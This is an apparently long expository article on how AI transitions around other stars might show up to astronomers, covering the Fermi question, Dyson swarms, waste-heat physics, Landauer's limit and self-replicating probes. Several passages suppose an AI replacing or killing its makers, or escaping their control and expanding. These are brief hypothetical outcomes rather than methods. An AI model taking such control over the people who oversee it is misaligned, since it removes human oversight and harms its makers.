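# What successful or failed AI transitions elsewhere would look like to astronomers

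## The silent sky and the possible outcomes of an AI transition

Astronomers have looked for signs of technology beyond Earth since 1960 and have confirmed none. They call any observable effect of technology a technosignature, whether or not its makers meant it to be seen. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) lists the main kinds as artificial beacons, large engineering works around stars, artifacts left in the solar system, and visitors on Earth.

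Most astronomers who search for other civilizations write about technology in general. Fewer writers ask about artificial intelligence in particular, and about what happens when a civilization builds machines more capable than itself. An AI transition is that period and everything that follows from it. Nobody has a completed transition to study. If other civilizations have been through one, the results may be visible from Earth. Seeing no results is also evidence, but it is weaker and harder to interpret.

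### The Fermi question and the Great Filter

Probably in the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked three colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos where everybody was, and they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. *Where Is Everybody?* (Jones, 1985) collects their accounts. One colleague, Herbert York, remembered Fermi multiplying rough odds for earthlike planets, life, humans and high technology, and concluding that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York remembered less clearly the reasons Fermi gave for their absence: interstellar flight may be impossible, or never worth the effort, or technological civilizations may not last long enough to achieve it.

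Michael Hart made a stronger argument in 1975. He reasoned that a spacefaring species would fill the Galaxy in a few million years, a short time compared with the Galaxy's age of roughly ten billion, and that since no one is here, no one else exists in it. Machine intelligence entered the debate early. In 1980 Frank Tipler replaced the colonists with machines, and estimated that a self-replicating constructor with about human intelligence could explore or settle the Galaxy in under 300 million years. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, objects that the argument belongs to Hart and Tipler, that it rests on several unproven assumptions (travel is feasible, settlers spread quickly, they reach Earth, they stay), and that radio searches have covered only a small part of the spectrum. Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, answers that the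 history of the name has no bearing on whether the problem is real. Gray seems right about the logic, since silence by itself contradicts nothing, but any account of other civilizations still has to be consistent with that silence.

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) considers what that fact implies for humanity's prospects. He lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization spreading across the universe: a suitable star system, self-reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present state, and a "colonization explosion". None of the billion trillion stars in our past universe appears to have produced such a civilization. The Great Filter is whatever step or steps make it so rare for dead matter to become a lasting, expanding civilization. Humanity has already been lucky if the hard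 steps are in the past, but if they lie ahead, something stops nearly everyone who gets this far. The easier the earlier steps were, the more of the filter remains. No single step has to be extremely unlikely. Hanson counts about eleven candidate hard steps, and if each had an average chance of one in a hundred, the chance of passing all of them would be one in 10²², low enough that 10²¹ stars would probably produce no expanding civilization.

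Hanson's later essay *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (2021) defines the filter's end point as a civilization "big and visible on astronomical scales". By that definition, a civilization that lives well around one star for a billion years, unseen, has not passed the filter. Whether AI is part of the filter is disputed.

### Dyson's proposal and the Kardashev scale

The first searches listened for radio signals, which works only if somebody transmits. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested a way around this. Dyson (1960), in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, started from the likelihood that any beings we observe have had technology for millions of years, and assumed that they had grown until they ran short of matter or energy. In a system like ours the limits would be the mass of Jupiter and the output of the Sun. Dyson offered some arithmetic to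 show that neither is absurd as a target:

- Growth of 1% a year multiplies an industry by a trillion in about 3,000 years.
- Taking Jupiter apart needs as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years.
- Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, makes a layer two to three metres thick, which leaves room for people and for machinery to collect the sunlight.

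From outside, such a system would be a dark object at 200 to 300 kelvin. It would radiate as much power as the star inside it, but at infrared wavelengths around 10 microns, because the energy a civilization uses must leave as heat. The Earth's atmosphere is transparent at those wavelengths, so Dyson proposed searching with the telescopes of the day, starting with visible stars that give off more infrared light than expected. The paper is about "intelligent beings" and does not mention AI, but its growth argument would also apply to machines, provided they kept growing.

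The method is attractive because it assumes little about motives. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) relies only on conservation of energy, the laws of thermodynamics and the impossibility of travel much faster than light. However, a warm object is harder to interpret than a suitable radio signal, which would be plainly artificial. The object might be dust, so astronomers have to rule out every natural explanation before they can conclude that someone built it.

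A Dyson sphere is any collection of technology around a star, including a swarm of satellites (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026). The name has misled readers, in part because Dyson wrote of a shell. Detection depends on the covering fraction, α, which is the share of a star's or galaxy's starlight that the structures absorb.

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev supplied the usual yardstick for civilizations of this size in 1964. In the original wording, which the website Centauri Dreams reproduces, a Type I civilization used about as much energy as humanity did then, a Type II could harness the output of its own star, and a Type III commanded energy on the scale of its galaxy. Astronomers now usually take Type I to mean a planet's whole supply. Carl Sagan later put round numbers on the types, 10¹⁶, 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ watts, which makes the scale continuous:

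K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is the civilization's power in watts. Each whole type is a ten-billionfold increase. Humanity stands at about 0.72, and the Sun puts out tens of trillions of times the power that people now generate.

*Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (Lacki 2025) calls the Kardashev scale convenient "if sometimes contentious". The scale measures only power, which leaves a trace that telescopes can detect. Corbet tentatively suggests a parallel scale for machine intelligence, on which Type I machines match the intelligence of one individual, Type II a planet's whole population, and Type III the combined populations of a galaxy, but concedes that nobody knows how to measure this even on Earth.

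### Four outcomes and a rival explanation

An AI transition could end in many ways. From a great distance they reduce to four:

1. AI that serves its makers carries them, or their projects, to other stars. The result is an expansionist civilization, one whose people or machines spread to other stars and visibly use their resources.
2. AI replaces its makers and then expands. The builders are dead or powerless, and their machines take the matter and the starlight.
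3. Something survives, but little of it shows. An inward-turning civilization stays compact, dormant or frugal. Its makers may be flourishing with the help of their machines, or the machines may have supplanted them and stayed at home.
4. The makers die out and leave no machine successor. AI may have killed them and then failed in its turn, or a war or an ecological collapse may have come first.

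How well an AI transition went for its makers doesn't determine how much an astronomer could see, because expansion looks much the same whoever is in charge. Hanson expects expansion on evolutionary grounds, since the lineages that reproduce most end up holding most of the resources. He expected the colonists to be machine intelligences anyway, either artificial or copied from brains, in probes weighing less than a kilogram. He argues that even probes built to hunt down other life would probably settle the systems they visited, because settling gives them more probes and denies resources to competitors. If that is right, an AI takeover could be as visible as a successful transition, and it would do little to explain an empty sky.

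A detection would also not show whether the AI or its makers had ended up in control. Astronomers could infer from waste heat how much power a civilization uses and at what temperature it sheds the heat. According to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026), waste heat does not determine how many operations the machines perform or how much energy each one takes. It would offer even less evidence of whose purposes the operations served.

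A silent sky could also have many explanations. Corbet favors one in which the Galaxy has a modest number of civilizations, perhaps 100,000 on an admittedly arbitrary estimate, whose technology has all levelled off well short of Type II. They send few probes because the probes find little that is new, and because they fear what a vast number of intelligent devices might become, which Corbet compares to present-day worries about AI. Although these civilizations are doing fine, astronomers on Earth might not be able to distinguish their Galaxy from one in which every civilization had destroyed itself.

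Any explanation that relies on civilisations staying quiet or going extinct has to cover nearly all of them, because a single exception could fill a galaxy. Wright and colleagues call it the "monocultural fallacy" to explain the silence by one behaviour that every alien species is supposed to share. Hanson points out that even if only one world in a million at our stage avoided destroying itself, that would account for only six of the roughly 21 powers of ten that the filter has to cover. The objection is weaker against a physical limit that applies to everyone, which is why Corbet relies more on limits to technology than on alien tastes.

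The sky may instead be silent because civilizations hardly ever arise, an explanation that requires no AI transitions. Estimates of their number usually start from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the lifetime of a detectable civilization. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how badly single best guesses for such factors can mislead. In its toy example, the chance of a civilization at any one star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should hold about 100 civilizations, with practically no chance of holding none. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

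The real uncertainties are far wider, above all for the origin of life. When Sandberg and colleagues included them, they found a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the Galaxy, before accounting for the silence. Including the silence raised that figure to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which evidence they counted, and gave a 39% to 85% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. These probabilities reflect how little we know, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen. But they show that the sky could look as it does even if nothing goes wrong late in a civilization's life, with AI or with anything else.

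### How a null result becomes an upper limit

A search that finds nothing is a null result, and it can still yield a number. Suppose a fraction f of all galaxies host the thing sought, and astronomers examine N galaxies chosen without regard to it. The chance that all N turn out empty is (1 − f)^N. If f were large, that chance would be tiny, so an empty survey rules out large values of f. By convention, astronomers look for the value at which the chance falls to 5%:

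(1 − f)^N = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

This is the 95% upper limit. Doctors use the same rule to estimate the risk of a complication they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for series of more than 30 patients, when surgeons might be tempted to report a risk of zero.

If a survey of 100 galaxies finds nothing, the upper limit on the share of galaxies that host what it was looking for is 3%. If the true share were 3%, a survey of that size would still find nothing about one time in twenty. For a survey of 20,000 galaxies, the limit is 0.015%, or about one galaxy in 6,700.

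Both cases are close to real ones, which show that N must count only the objects in which the signal would have been detected. Curtis and colleagues examined 129 galaxies and found no swarms, so the plain rule gives a limit of 3/129, or 2.3%. They also tested their method by adding artificial swarms to the galaxies' measured light, and it missed some. Their published limit for swarms with α = 0.25 is therefore higher, at 2.6%, which is what the rule would give for about 115 galaxies.

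In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) write the upper limit on the fraction of galaxies with waste heat above a chosen brightness as 3/N_eff, where N_eff is the number of galaxies in which their data would have revealed it. For very bright waste heat, all 19,617 of their galaxies count, and the limit is 0.0153%. For swarms at 300 kelvin that take about 21% of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way, N_eff is about 18,600 and the limit is 0.0161%. Fainter swarms would have been detectable in fewer of the galaxies, so the limit on them is weaker.

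Objects that do not belong in the sample also dilute it. *What if we find nothing?* (Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect for surveys of planets. If 20 of 100 supposedly rocky planets are really small gas planets, the survey is equivalent to one of 80 rocky planets, and the limit rises from 3% to 3.75%.

The limit also applies to galaxies rather than civilizations. The fraction of galaxies with a visible swarm is the fraction in which anyone goes through an AI transition (or reaches that scale some other way), multiplied by the share of those in which visible expansion follows. A limit of 0.015% constrains only the product. It could mean that every such transition ends in expansion but only one galaxy in 10,000 has ever had one, or that every galaxy has had one and almost none led to anything astronomers could see.

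Sandberg and colleagues distinguish individual failures, in which a search overlooks a civilization it would normally detect, from systematic failures, in which it could not recognize that kind of civilization anywhere. More observations soon outweigh individual failures but do not help with systematic ones. If an AI civilization gives off too little heat to stand out from its galaxy, N_eff is zero whether the survey covers 100 galaxies or 20,000, and the rule sets no limit.

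## Waste heat: what a large energy user cannot easily hide

The heat a civilization gives off depends mainly on how much energy it takes in, and hardly at all on how it uses that energy. A machine that runs for a long time must send out as much energy each second as it receives, or it would keep getting hotter. Nearly every use turns the energy into heat, as when friction slows a train, an animal burns its food, or currents flow through a processor. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calls such uses dissipative. Computation is one of them, and differs only in that people measure it by the number of operations instead of the energy spent.

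Even a machine with no friction or leaks would have to give off some heat, because of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. An amount of heat Q at temperature T carries entropy Q/T, so each joule carries more entropy at a lower temperature. Sunlight comes from a surface at about 5,800 kelvin. A machine that sheds its heat at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, sends out about 19 times as much entropy per joule as the sunlight brought in. It can therefore turn most of the incoming energy into useful work, but it must release the rest as heat to carry away the entropy, which cannot be destroyed.

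Astronomers can therefore search for waste heat without guessing at motives. A forest, a city and an AI that has replaced its makers must all give off as much energy as they take in. The design doesn't matter much either. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a Dyson sphere would leave a waste-heat signature however it was built. The argument assumes that the civilization uses a lot of energy, that it has done so long enough to reach a steady state, and that no unknown physics gives it another way to get rid of energy.

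### The AGENT energy balance

Wright, Griffith and colleagues (2014), in the second paper of the Ĝ series, turned this account into a formula that astronomers can fit to stars and galaxies. They call it AGENT, after its five parameters: alpha, gamma, epsilon, nu and a temperature. Supply stands on the left and disposal on the right:

α + ε = γ + ν

All four terms are fractions of the available starlight. This is the light falling on the planet for a civilization on one planet, the star's output for a civilization around a star, and the light of all the galaxy's stars for a civilization that fills a galaxy.

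- α is the starlight that the civilization intercepts, which is the covering fraction. It cannot exceed 1.
- ε is the power it gets from anything else, such as fossil fuel or nuclear reactors.
- γ is the waste heat that leaves as thermal radiation.
- ν is the power that leaves in any other form, including radio and laser beams, neutrinos, moving objects, and energy turned into mass.

The fifth parameter, T_waste, is the temperature of the waste heat. It determines the wavelength at which astronomers should look, but it is not part of the balance.

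If starlight supplies nearly all the power (ε ≈ 0) and nearly all of that power ends up as heat (ν ≈ 0), the formula reduces to α = γ. A swarm that blocks a tenth of a star's light then gives off a tenth of the star's output as infrared. Most searches rely on these two assumptions, which reduce the result to a single number.

Humanity does not fit the simple case. By the 2014 figures, our solar panels intercepted about a ten-millionth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, while fuel and reactors supplied power equal to about a ten-thousandth of that sunlight. Our waste heat therefore matched ε rather than α, and raised the Earth's infrared glow by 0.01%. Photosynthetic life uses far more energy, with α and γ both around 0.05. Neither would stand out as heat from a distance, because a planet already absorbs most of its sunlight and re-emits it as infrared. A swarm around a star is different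 because it catches light that would otherwise escape into space.

Such a swarm is easier to find by its heat than by the light it blocks. Stars give off little of their energy at long infrared wavelengths, so a modest amount of waste heat overwhelms them there. In the long-wavelength limit, the brightness of the whole system changes by a factor of

1 − α + γ (T* / T_waste)³

where T* is the temperature of the starlight. For a galaxy whose stars average 4,000 K, with 15% of the light turned into heat at 255 K, this comes to almost 600. In visible light the same galaxy would be only 15% dimmer, which astronomers could easily put down to dust or to an error in its distance.

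### A full swarm around the Sun

For a swarm that catches all of the Sun's light and turns it into heat, the temperature follows from the size. A warm black surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, so a sphere of radius R around a star of luminosity L settles where

L = 4πR²σT⁴

The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a surface at 300 K radiates 459 watts per square metre. To radiate all of that power at 300 K, the swarm needs an area of 8.3 × 10²³ square metres, which puts it 1.7 astronomical units (AU, the Earth–Sun distance) from the Sun, a little outside the orbit of Mars. Its emission peaks at 9.7 microns, close to the 10 microns that Dyson suggested in 1960. At 1 AU the swarm would be hotter, at about 390 K.

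If the swarm is cooled to 30 K, each square metre radiates 10,000 times less, so the swarm needs 10,000 times the area to radiate the same total power. Its radius must then be 100 times larger, or 172 AU, almost six times as far out as Neptune. These figures treat the swarm as a closed surface that radiates only outward. Panels in a sparse swarm can also radiate inward through the gaps, which makes them somewhat cooler at the same distance.

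A swarm around a fainter star must be smaller to reach the same temperature. *Dyson spheres on H–R diagram* (Amiri 2026) applies the same balance to red dwarfs, the most common stars, and to white dwarfs, the cooling remnants of stars like the Sun. A sphere half an AU from a typical red dwarf would be at 157 K. By the same scaling, a 300 K sphere would fit within 0.14 AU of that star, and within about 2.3 million kilometres of one of Amiri's white dwarfs.

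### Landauer's limit

If the users are machines, the obvious thing to ask of their energy is how much computing it buys. The physicist Rolf Landauer found a lower bound on the price in 1961. Erasing one bit releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is certainly 0, so the memory has lost entropy of k ln 2. The surroundings must gain at least that much, and at temperature T this takes kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature the bound is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and present computers use about a billion times more, according to Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*.

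Dividing the Sun's output by this figure gives about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second at 300 K. Colder swarms get more for the same power:

| Temperature | Radius of a full swarm | Peak wavelength | Bit erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 AU | 2.9 microns | 4 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | 9.7 microns | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 100 K | 15 AU | 29 microns | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 30 K | 172 AU | 97 microns | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ |
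| 10 K | 1,550 AU | 290 microns | 4 × 10⁴⁸ |

Cooling only the processors would not reduce the energy needed per computation. To move heat Q from a processor at temperature T to a radiator at a higher temperature T_r, even a perfect refrigerator consumes energy of Q(T_r − T)/T. That energy also becomes heat, so the radiator must shed a total of Q × T_r/T. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit at 4 K inside a 300 K swarm is therefore the same as at 300 K. To use less energy per computation, the civilization has to cool its outermost surface, which means building a larger one.

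### How large and how warm a swarm should be

Wright's 2023 paper asks which swarm makes the best use of its material, within the limits that physics sets and with no guesses about engineering. For computing at Landauer's limit, the maximum rate is

r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

The last factor is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of the energy an engine can extract as work between a source at T* and a sink at T. The 4/3 arises because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy than the same energy leaving as ordinary heat at the same temperature. At 300 K the two corrections together raise the plain estimate by about a quarter, to 1.7 × 10⁴⁷.

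With unlimited material, the best swarm would be as large and cold as possible, but the gains from added mass shrink quickly. A sphere at about 1 AU can turn about 95% of the starlight into work, and halving the remaining waste would take 16 times the mass. Computing gains a little more from size because operations use less energy at lower temperatures, but doubling the mass raises the computing rate by only about 20%.

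Builders with little material would do best to put it as close to the star as the hardware can stand. A small panel catches more light the nearer it is, and this outweighs the loss in efficiency until the panel is nearly as hot as the star. Wright's formula puts the optimum distance at around 1.6 times the star's radius, where any known material would melt, so in practice the melting point limits how close the panels can be. As the builders add more panels, the panels begin to shade one another, and moving the swarm outward becomes worthwhile.

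Even a finished swarm would probably let some starlight through. Wright finds that panels on random orbits work best at an optical depth of a few. At an optical depth of 2, about 14% of the light escapes. Observers would still see the star in visible light, but it would be dimmed and have a large infrared excess.

Wright also examined the "Matrioshka brain", Robert Bradbury's proposal for a giant computer made of nested shells, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. If the shells compute at Landauer's limit, the inner ones add nothing to the total computing rate. Ignoring constant factors, an inner shell at temperature T₁ computes at a rate of 1/T₁ − 1/T*, where T* is the star's temperature, and an outer shell at T₂ adds 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The sum is 1/T₂ − 1/T*, the same rate the outer shell would reach alone.

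The result changes for machines that run far above the limit, as ours do, if the energy they need per operation does not depend on temperature. They can use the same energy several times before it escapes, although the escaping power still equals the star's output. Five shells at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K could do work equal to 3.6 times that output, and an infinite number between the same temperatures would reach only 5.4 times.

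The analysis suggests searching for warm objects. A civilization that has covered only a small part of its star should give off heat in the mid-infrared or near-infrared, and conceivably in visible light. One that has covered nearly all of its star has little reason to spread out much further. Wright, Griffith and colleagues had earlier chosen 150 to 600 K as a reasonable range, partly because rock and most metals are solid at those temperatures. These conclusions assume that material is hard to gather, and Wright acknowledges that real Dyson spheres might look quite different.

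### Colder radiators

The simplest way to avoid detection in a mid-infrared survey is to radiate waste heat at a lower temperature. A full Dyson swarm at 30 K radiates as much heat as one at 300 K, but at around 100 microns instead of 10, and the main surveys for Dyson spheres did not cover those longer wavelengths.

In *Slysh haloes*, Garrett (2026) argues that old civilizations should be found in thin, partial swarms at about 5 to 28 K, which around a star like the Sun means 100 to 3,000 AU out. These haloes are named after V. I. Slysh, who in 1985 proposed searching for cold spheres. In an argument that explicitly includes AI, Garrett expects computing to dominate the energy use of mature civilizations, and cites current plans for solar-powered data centres in orbit as a possible first step.

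Garrett accepts Wright's equations but disagrees about which resource is scarce. Hot panels close to the star give the most computing per kilogram, but cold, distant ones give the most per joule, thirty times more at 10 K than at 300 K. A civilization that plans to last for billions of years might care more about saving energy. Cold panels also need not use much material. A film of 5 grams per square metre is within the range of present solar sails. A halo of such film at 12 K would use about a fifth of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, and give off 7 × 10¹⁹ watts, over three million times the power humanity uses. According to Garrett, existing telescopes could detect it from 10 parsecs (33 light-years) away.

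The weak point is the film, which has to be a computer as well as a sail. In an earlier review, *Dyson Spheres*, Wright (2020) notes that just carrying heat out to a distant radiator takes material. At 100 grams per square metre, the small halo would still need only a few times the mass of Ceres, but the mass of a complete 12 K shell around the Sun would rise from 0.4 Jupiters to about eight. A signal also takes a day to travel 172 AU, so machines that have to react to one another quickly would do better in a small, warm swarm. Garrett concedes that civilizations may prefer speed.

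My reading of the numbers would be that small cold haloes are affordable and complete ones probably are not, except around faint stars.

A complete 12 K shell of the thin film around a dim red dwarf would need only a fifth of the Earth's mass, because it would have much less power to radiate.

Cold swarms are large and can be bright enough to detect. A complete shell at 10 K, as luminous as the Sun and 100 parsecs away, would reach about 335 janskys (the radio astronomer's unit of brightness) at 545 gigahertz. The Planck satellite's catalogue is nearly complete down to about half a jansky at that frequency over much of the sky. But such a shell would be hard to recognise, because the Galaxy is full of cold dust clouds that look similar through a low-resolution telescope.

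There is also a limit to how cold a swarm can get without refrigeration. The cosmic microwave background fills space with radiation at 2.7 K, and starlight keeps any dark object in our part of the Galaxy at 3.5 to 4 K. A swarm would have to be colder than that to vanish against the background, so its builders would need to refrigerate its outer surface and get rid of the star's power in some form other than heat. Lacki has searched for whole galaxies at temperatures just above this limit, and Sandberg and colleagues suggested in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that civilizations might lie dormant until the limit drops.

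### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. An ordinary AND gate destroys information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, and in principle there is no minimum amount of heat that its steps must release.

Engineers have demonstrated a small part of this. In *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025) sent bits around a ring of 256 superconducting junctions as tiny magnetic vortices. Each shift of a bit from one junction to the next released less energy than Landauer's limit, kT ln 2, as long as the bits circled no more than about 1.4 billion times a second. This is consistent with Landauer's principle, because the limit applies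 to erasing bits and moving them erases nothing. But moving a bit is the simplest thing a computer does. A second ring, which included components that engineers have proposed for reversible logic, released about 16 times the limit.

Reversible machines still make errors, and correcting an error means erasing information. Wright's 2020 review notes that a star could then power as many erasures as before, but each would correct an error instead of completing a step of logic. If one step in a million went wrong, the same star could support roughly a million times as many steps.

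More efficient computers would not reduce the waste heat of a swarm that catches all of a star's light, because the swarm must still radiate all the energy it absorbs. They weaken the signal only if the civilization responds by catching less light. A civilization with a fixed amount of computation to do could become almost invisible this way, but one that always wants more would glow as brightly as ever. Its visibility therefore depends heavily on its motives, which otherwise play no part in the argument from waste heat.

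The entropy from erasures need not go into space, either. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that any matter not yet at its maximum entropy can absorb it, using one bit of spare capacity for each bit erased. Two bodies at different temperatures could serve as such a reservoir until their temperatures became equal. A reservoir hides the erasures only until it fills. If every atom could take one bit, a body with the mass of Jupiter would hold about 10⁵⁴ bits, and a swarm using the Sun's full output to erase bits at 300 K would fill it in about three months. The same reservoir might last a very long time for a reversible computer that erases few bits.

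### Storing the energy or beaming it away

A civilization that captures a star's whole output cannot avoid giving off waste heat for long by storing the energy. Chemical storage holds about one electronvolt per atom, so the Sun's output would fill a battery with the mass of Jupiter in under twenty years. Lifting matter against gravity is only slightly better, because the Sun gives off enough energy in less than a thousand years to take Jupiter apart and throw all of its matter out of the solar system. A civilization could hide its heat this way for a few centuries, but astronomers would have little chance of observing it during so short a period.

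The one store with enough room is mass itself. Wright's review suggests that a civilization might turn starlight into antimatter, which would give off little radiation. The Sun's whole output corresponds to about four million tonnes of matter and antimatter a second. In the AGENT balance this counts under ν, together with energy that leaves as a radio or laser beam, and the same limit applies to both. The process cannot destroy the entropy that arrived with the starlight, so some heat must still carry it off:

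γ / α ≥ T_waste / T*

A sphere at 1 AU that sent away as much of its energy as possible, as beams or antimatter, would still give off about 3% of the Sun's output as heat, or some 10²⁵ watts. Its temperature would be 160 K instead of 390 K, so the heat would peak at a longer wavelength, near 18 microns. If the sphere were complete, the missing starlight would be another clue.

Garrett dismisses both beaming and storage, arguing that neither can take a star's output indefinitely, but the reasons given apply only to storage. A civilization could beam energy away for as long as its star shines, though that energy would do no work at home. If the beam powers a settlement elsewhere, the heat appears there, and a survey of the whole galaxy would still count it. The energy stays hidden only if the beam leaves the galaxy or nobody ever uses it, and a civilization would need an unusual reason to collect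 a star's light for that.

### Energy sources other than starlight

A civilization that did not use starlight would leave its star undimmed, but it would still have to get rid of its heat. Wright, Griffith and colleagues give the example of a machine that feeds one Jupiter mass to a spinning black hole over five billion years and recovers 40% of the mass as energy. The machine produces about as much power as the Sun (ε = 1) without using starlight (α = 0). If all that power ends as heat (γ = 1), the infrared signal is as strong as a full Dyson sphere's.

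Energy sources other than starlight could even make a civilization easier to find. Starlight alone cannot raise γ above 1, but ε has no such limit. The Sun turns about a thousandth of its mass into energy during its lifetime, so a process that converted 40% of the same mass would provide 400 times as much (the paper gives 40,000, apparently by mistake). Garrett proposes testing whether a halo gives off more power than its star, in which case present-day starlight cannot be its only supply. The planets together hold about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so even converting all of it to energy would only match what the Sun emits over its lifetime.

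A civilization could remove the waste-heat signal altogether by using physics that we don't know or can barely use. Wright, Griffith and colleagues consider machines that work through the weak nuclear force and shed their heat as neutrinos, which would pass through our telescopes almost without trace. They also consider dark matter and dark energy, which might serve as both a power source and a place to put the waste. Nobody knows how to build either kind of machine, or whether the second is possible at all. But they concede that a search for waste heat would fail if such a technique were practical and every advanced civilization eventually found it.

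## Expanding AI: how fast it would spread and why we might not see it

A swarm of collectors around one star would supply enough energy to send probes to other stars and even other galaxies. If the probes can build copies of themselves, the senders need to launch only a few to each galaxy, and the copies can spread through the rest of it. This requires AI, or something close to it, because a probe that arrives millions of years after launch cannot rely on instructions from its senders. It must find an asteroid, mine it and build a factory by itself.

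The speed of the expansion also determines how long astronomers could watch it coming. A slow expansion would be visible for billions of years before it arrived, while one moving at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light from it.

### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated the resources humanity would need to send a probe to every galaxy it could ever reach. They rely on two general assumptions rather than detailed designs: people will eventually be able to imitate anything nature does, including self-replication and intelligence, and they will be able to automate any task they can perform.

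The energy comes from a Dyson swarm made out of Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. They use the power to mine rock, launch it into space and turn it into more collectors, which speed up the mining. If each batch takes five years to process and put in place, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the mass is removed in the last four. The finished swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power.

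The part of the probe that has to arrive weighs 30 grams in the main design, including its AI and its manipulator arms. That sounds absurdly small, but the smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn can build a tree that makes more acorns. As an upper limit they take 500 tonnes, from a self-reproducing probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on much more cautious assumptions. Electromagnetic guns or lasers powered by the swarm would do the launching, so a probe needs fuel only for stopping. Even so, this fuel makes up almost all of its mass:

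| Rocket for stopping | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Time to collect the energy for all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

With the 500-tonne replicator, the launches would use the swarm's whole output for between 900 and 11,000 years, which is still very short compared with the flight.

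Dust is one of the two weakest points in the design, by Armstrong and Sandberg's own account. (The other is the efficiency of the rockets.) At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through is

R = exp(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the most distant targets this comes to about 31, and they allow 40. With ten times as much dust it would be about 7 × 10¹⁴, and the plan would fail beyond the nearest galaxies unless the probes had shields.

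The same calculation run backwards gives the number of galaxies from which probes could have reached us by now. That number is about 2.6 million if the probes set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they set out five billion years ago at 99% of light speed. If such expansions ever happen, the absence of visitors is therefore evidence about millions of galaxies as well as our own. A civilization might need only a few decades between acquiring dangerous technologies and finishing its launches, which would leave little time for a disaster to prevent the expansion. The disaster would also have to leave behind no AI that could launch the probes itself.

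Armstrong and Sandberg list several motives for expanding, any of which would be enough. A faction might want to spread or to escape, a government might send "police probes" ahead to stop it, and a cautious civilization might expand only so that nobody else could do so first. They disagree with Hanson's view that evolution would favor the greediest colonists. If a civilization sends probes directly from its home system to distant galaxies, only two or three generations of probes separate home from the farthest colony, so selection has little time to work. The colonies could probably keep whatever goals the first AI had.

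Carl Sagan and William Newman raised an older objection in 1983, arguing that self-replicating probes would be too dangerous and uncontrollable for any civilization to build. Their argument holds only if every civilization tries to be careful and succeeds. An AI that had escaped its makers' control would have no obvious reason to share their caution.

### Filling one galaxy

Expansion within a galaxy requires much less. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) simulates settlement by slow, short-range ships. It does not discuss AI and avoids assumptions about motives. In its model, a settlement is anything that can launch another probe, so it could be a colony of people or a factory run by machines.

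Whether settlement can spread depends on the average number of targets within reach, roughly

η = fρd³

where f is the fraction of systems that are suitable, ρ is the density of stars and d is the range of a ship. Near the Sun, a range of ten light years gives η = 2.3f. If the stars stood still, settlers could hop freely from system to system only when η was above about 0.88, which means that about 38% of systems would have to be suitable. Below that, they would be stuck on islands.

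But stars drift past one another at around 30 kilometres per second, so an isolated settlement eventually finds a new target in range. The fastest stars also carry their settlements along at about 100 kilometres per second, fast enough to cross the Galaxy in 300 million years however slow the ships are. With ships close to the speed of light, the crossing takes about 100,000 years. Filling in the stars behind the front with 100 billion settlements takes only about 36 doublings. The Galaxy is old enough for those doublings unless each settlement waits more than 270 million years between launches.

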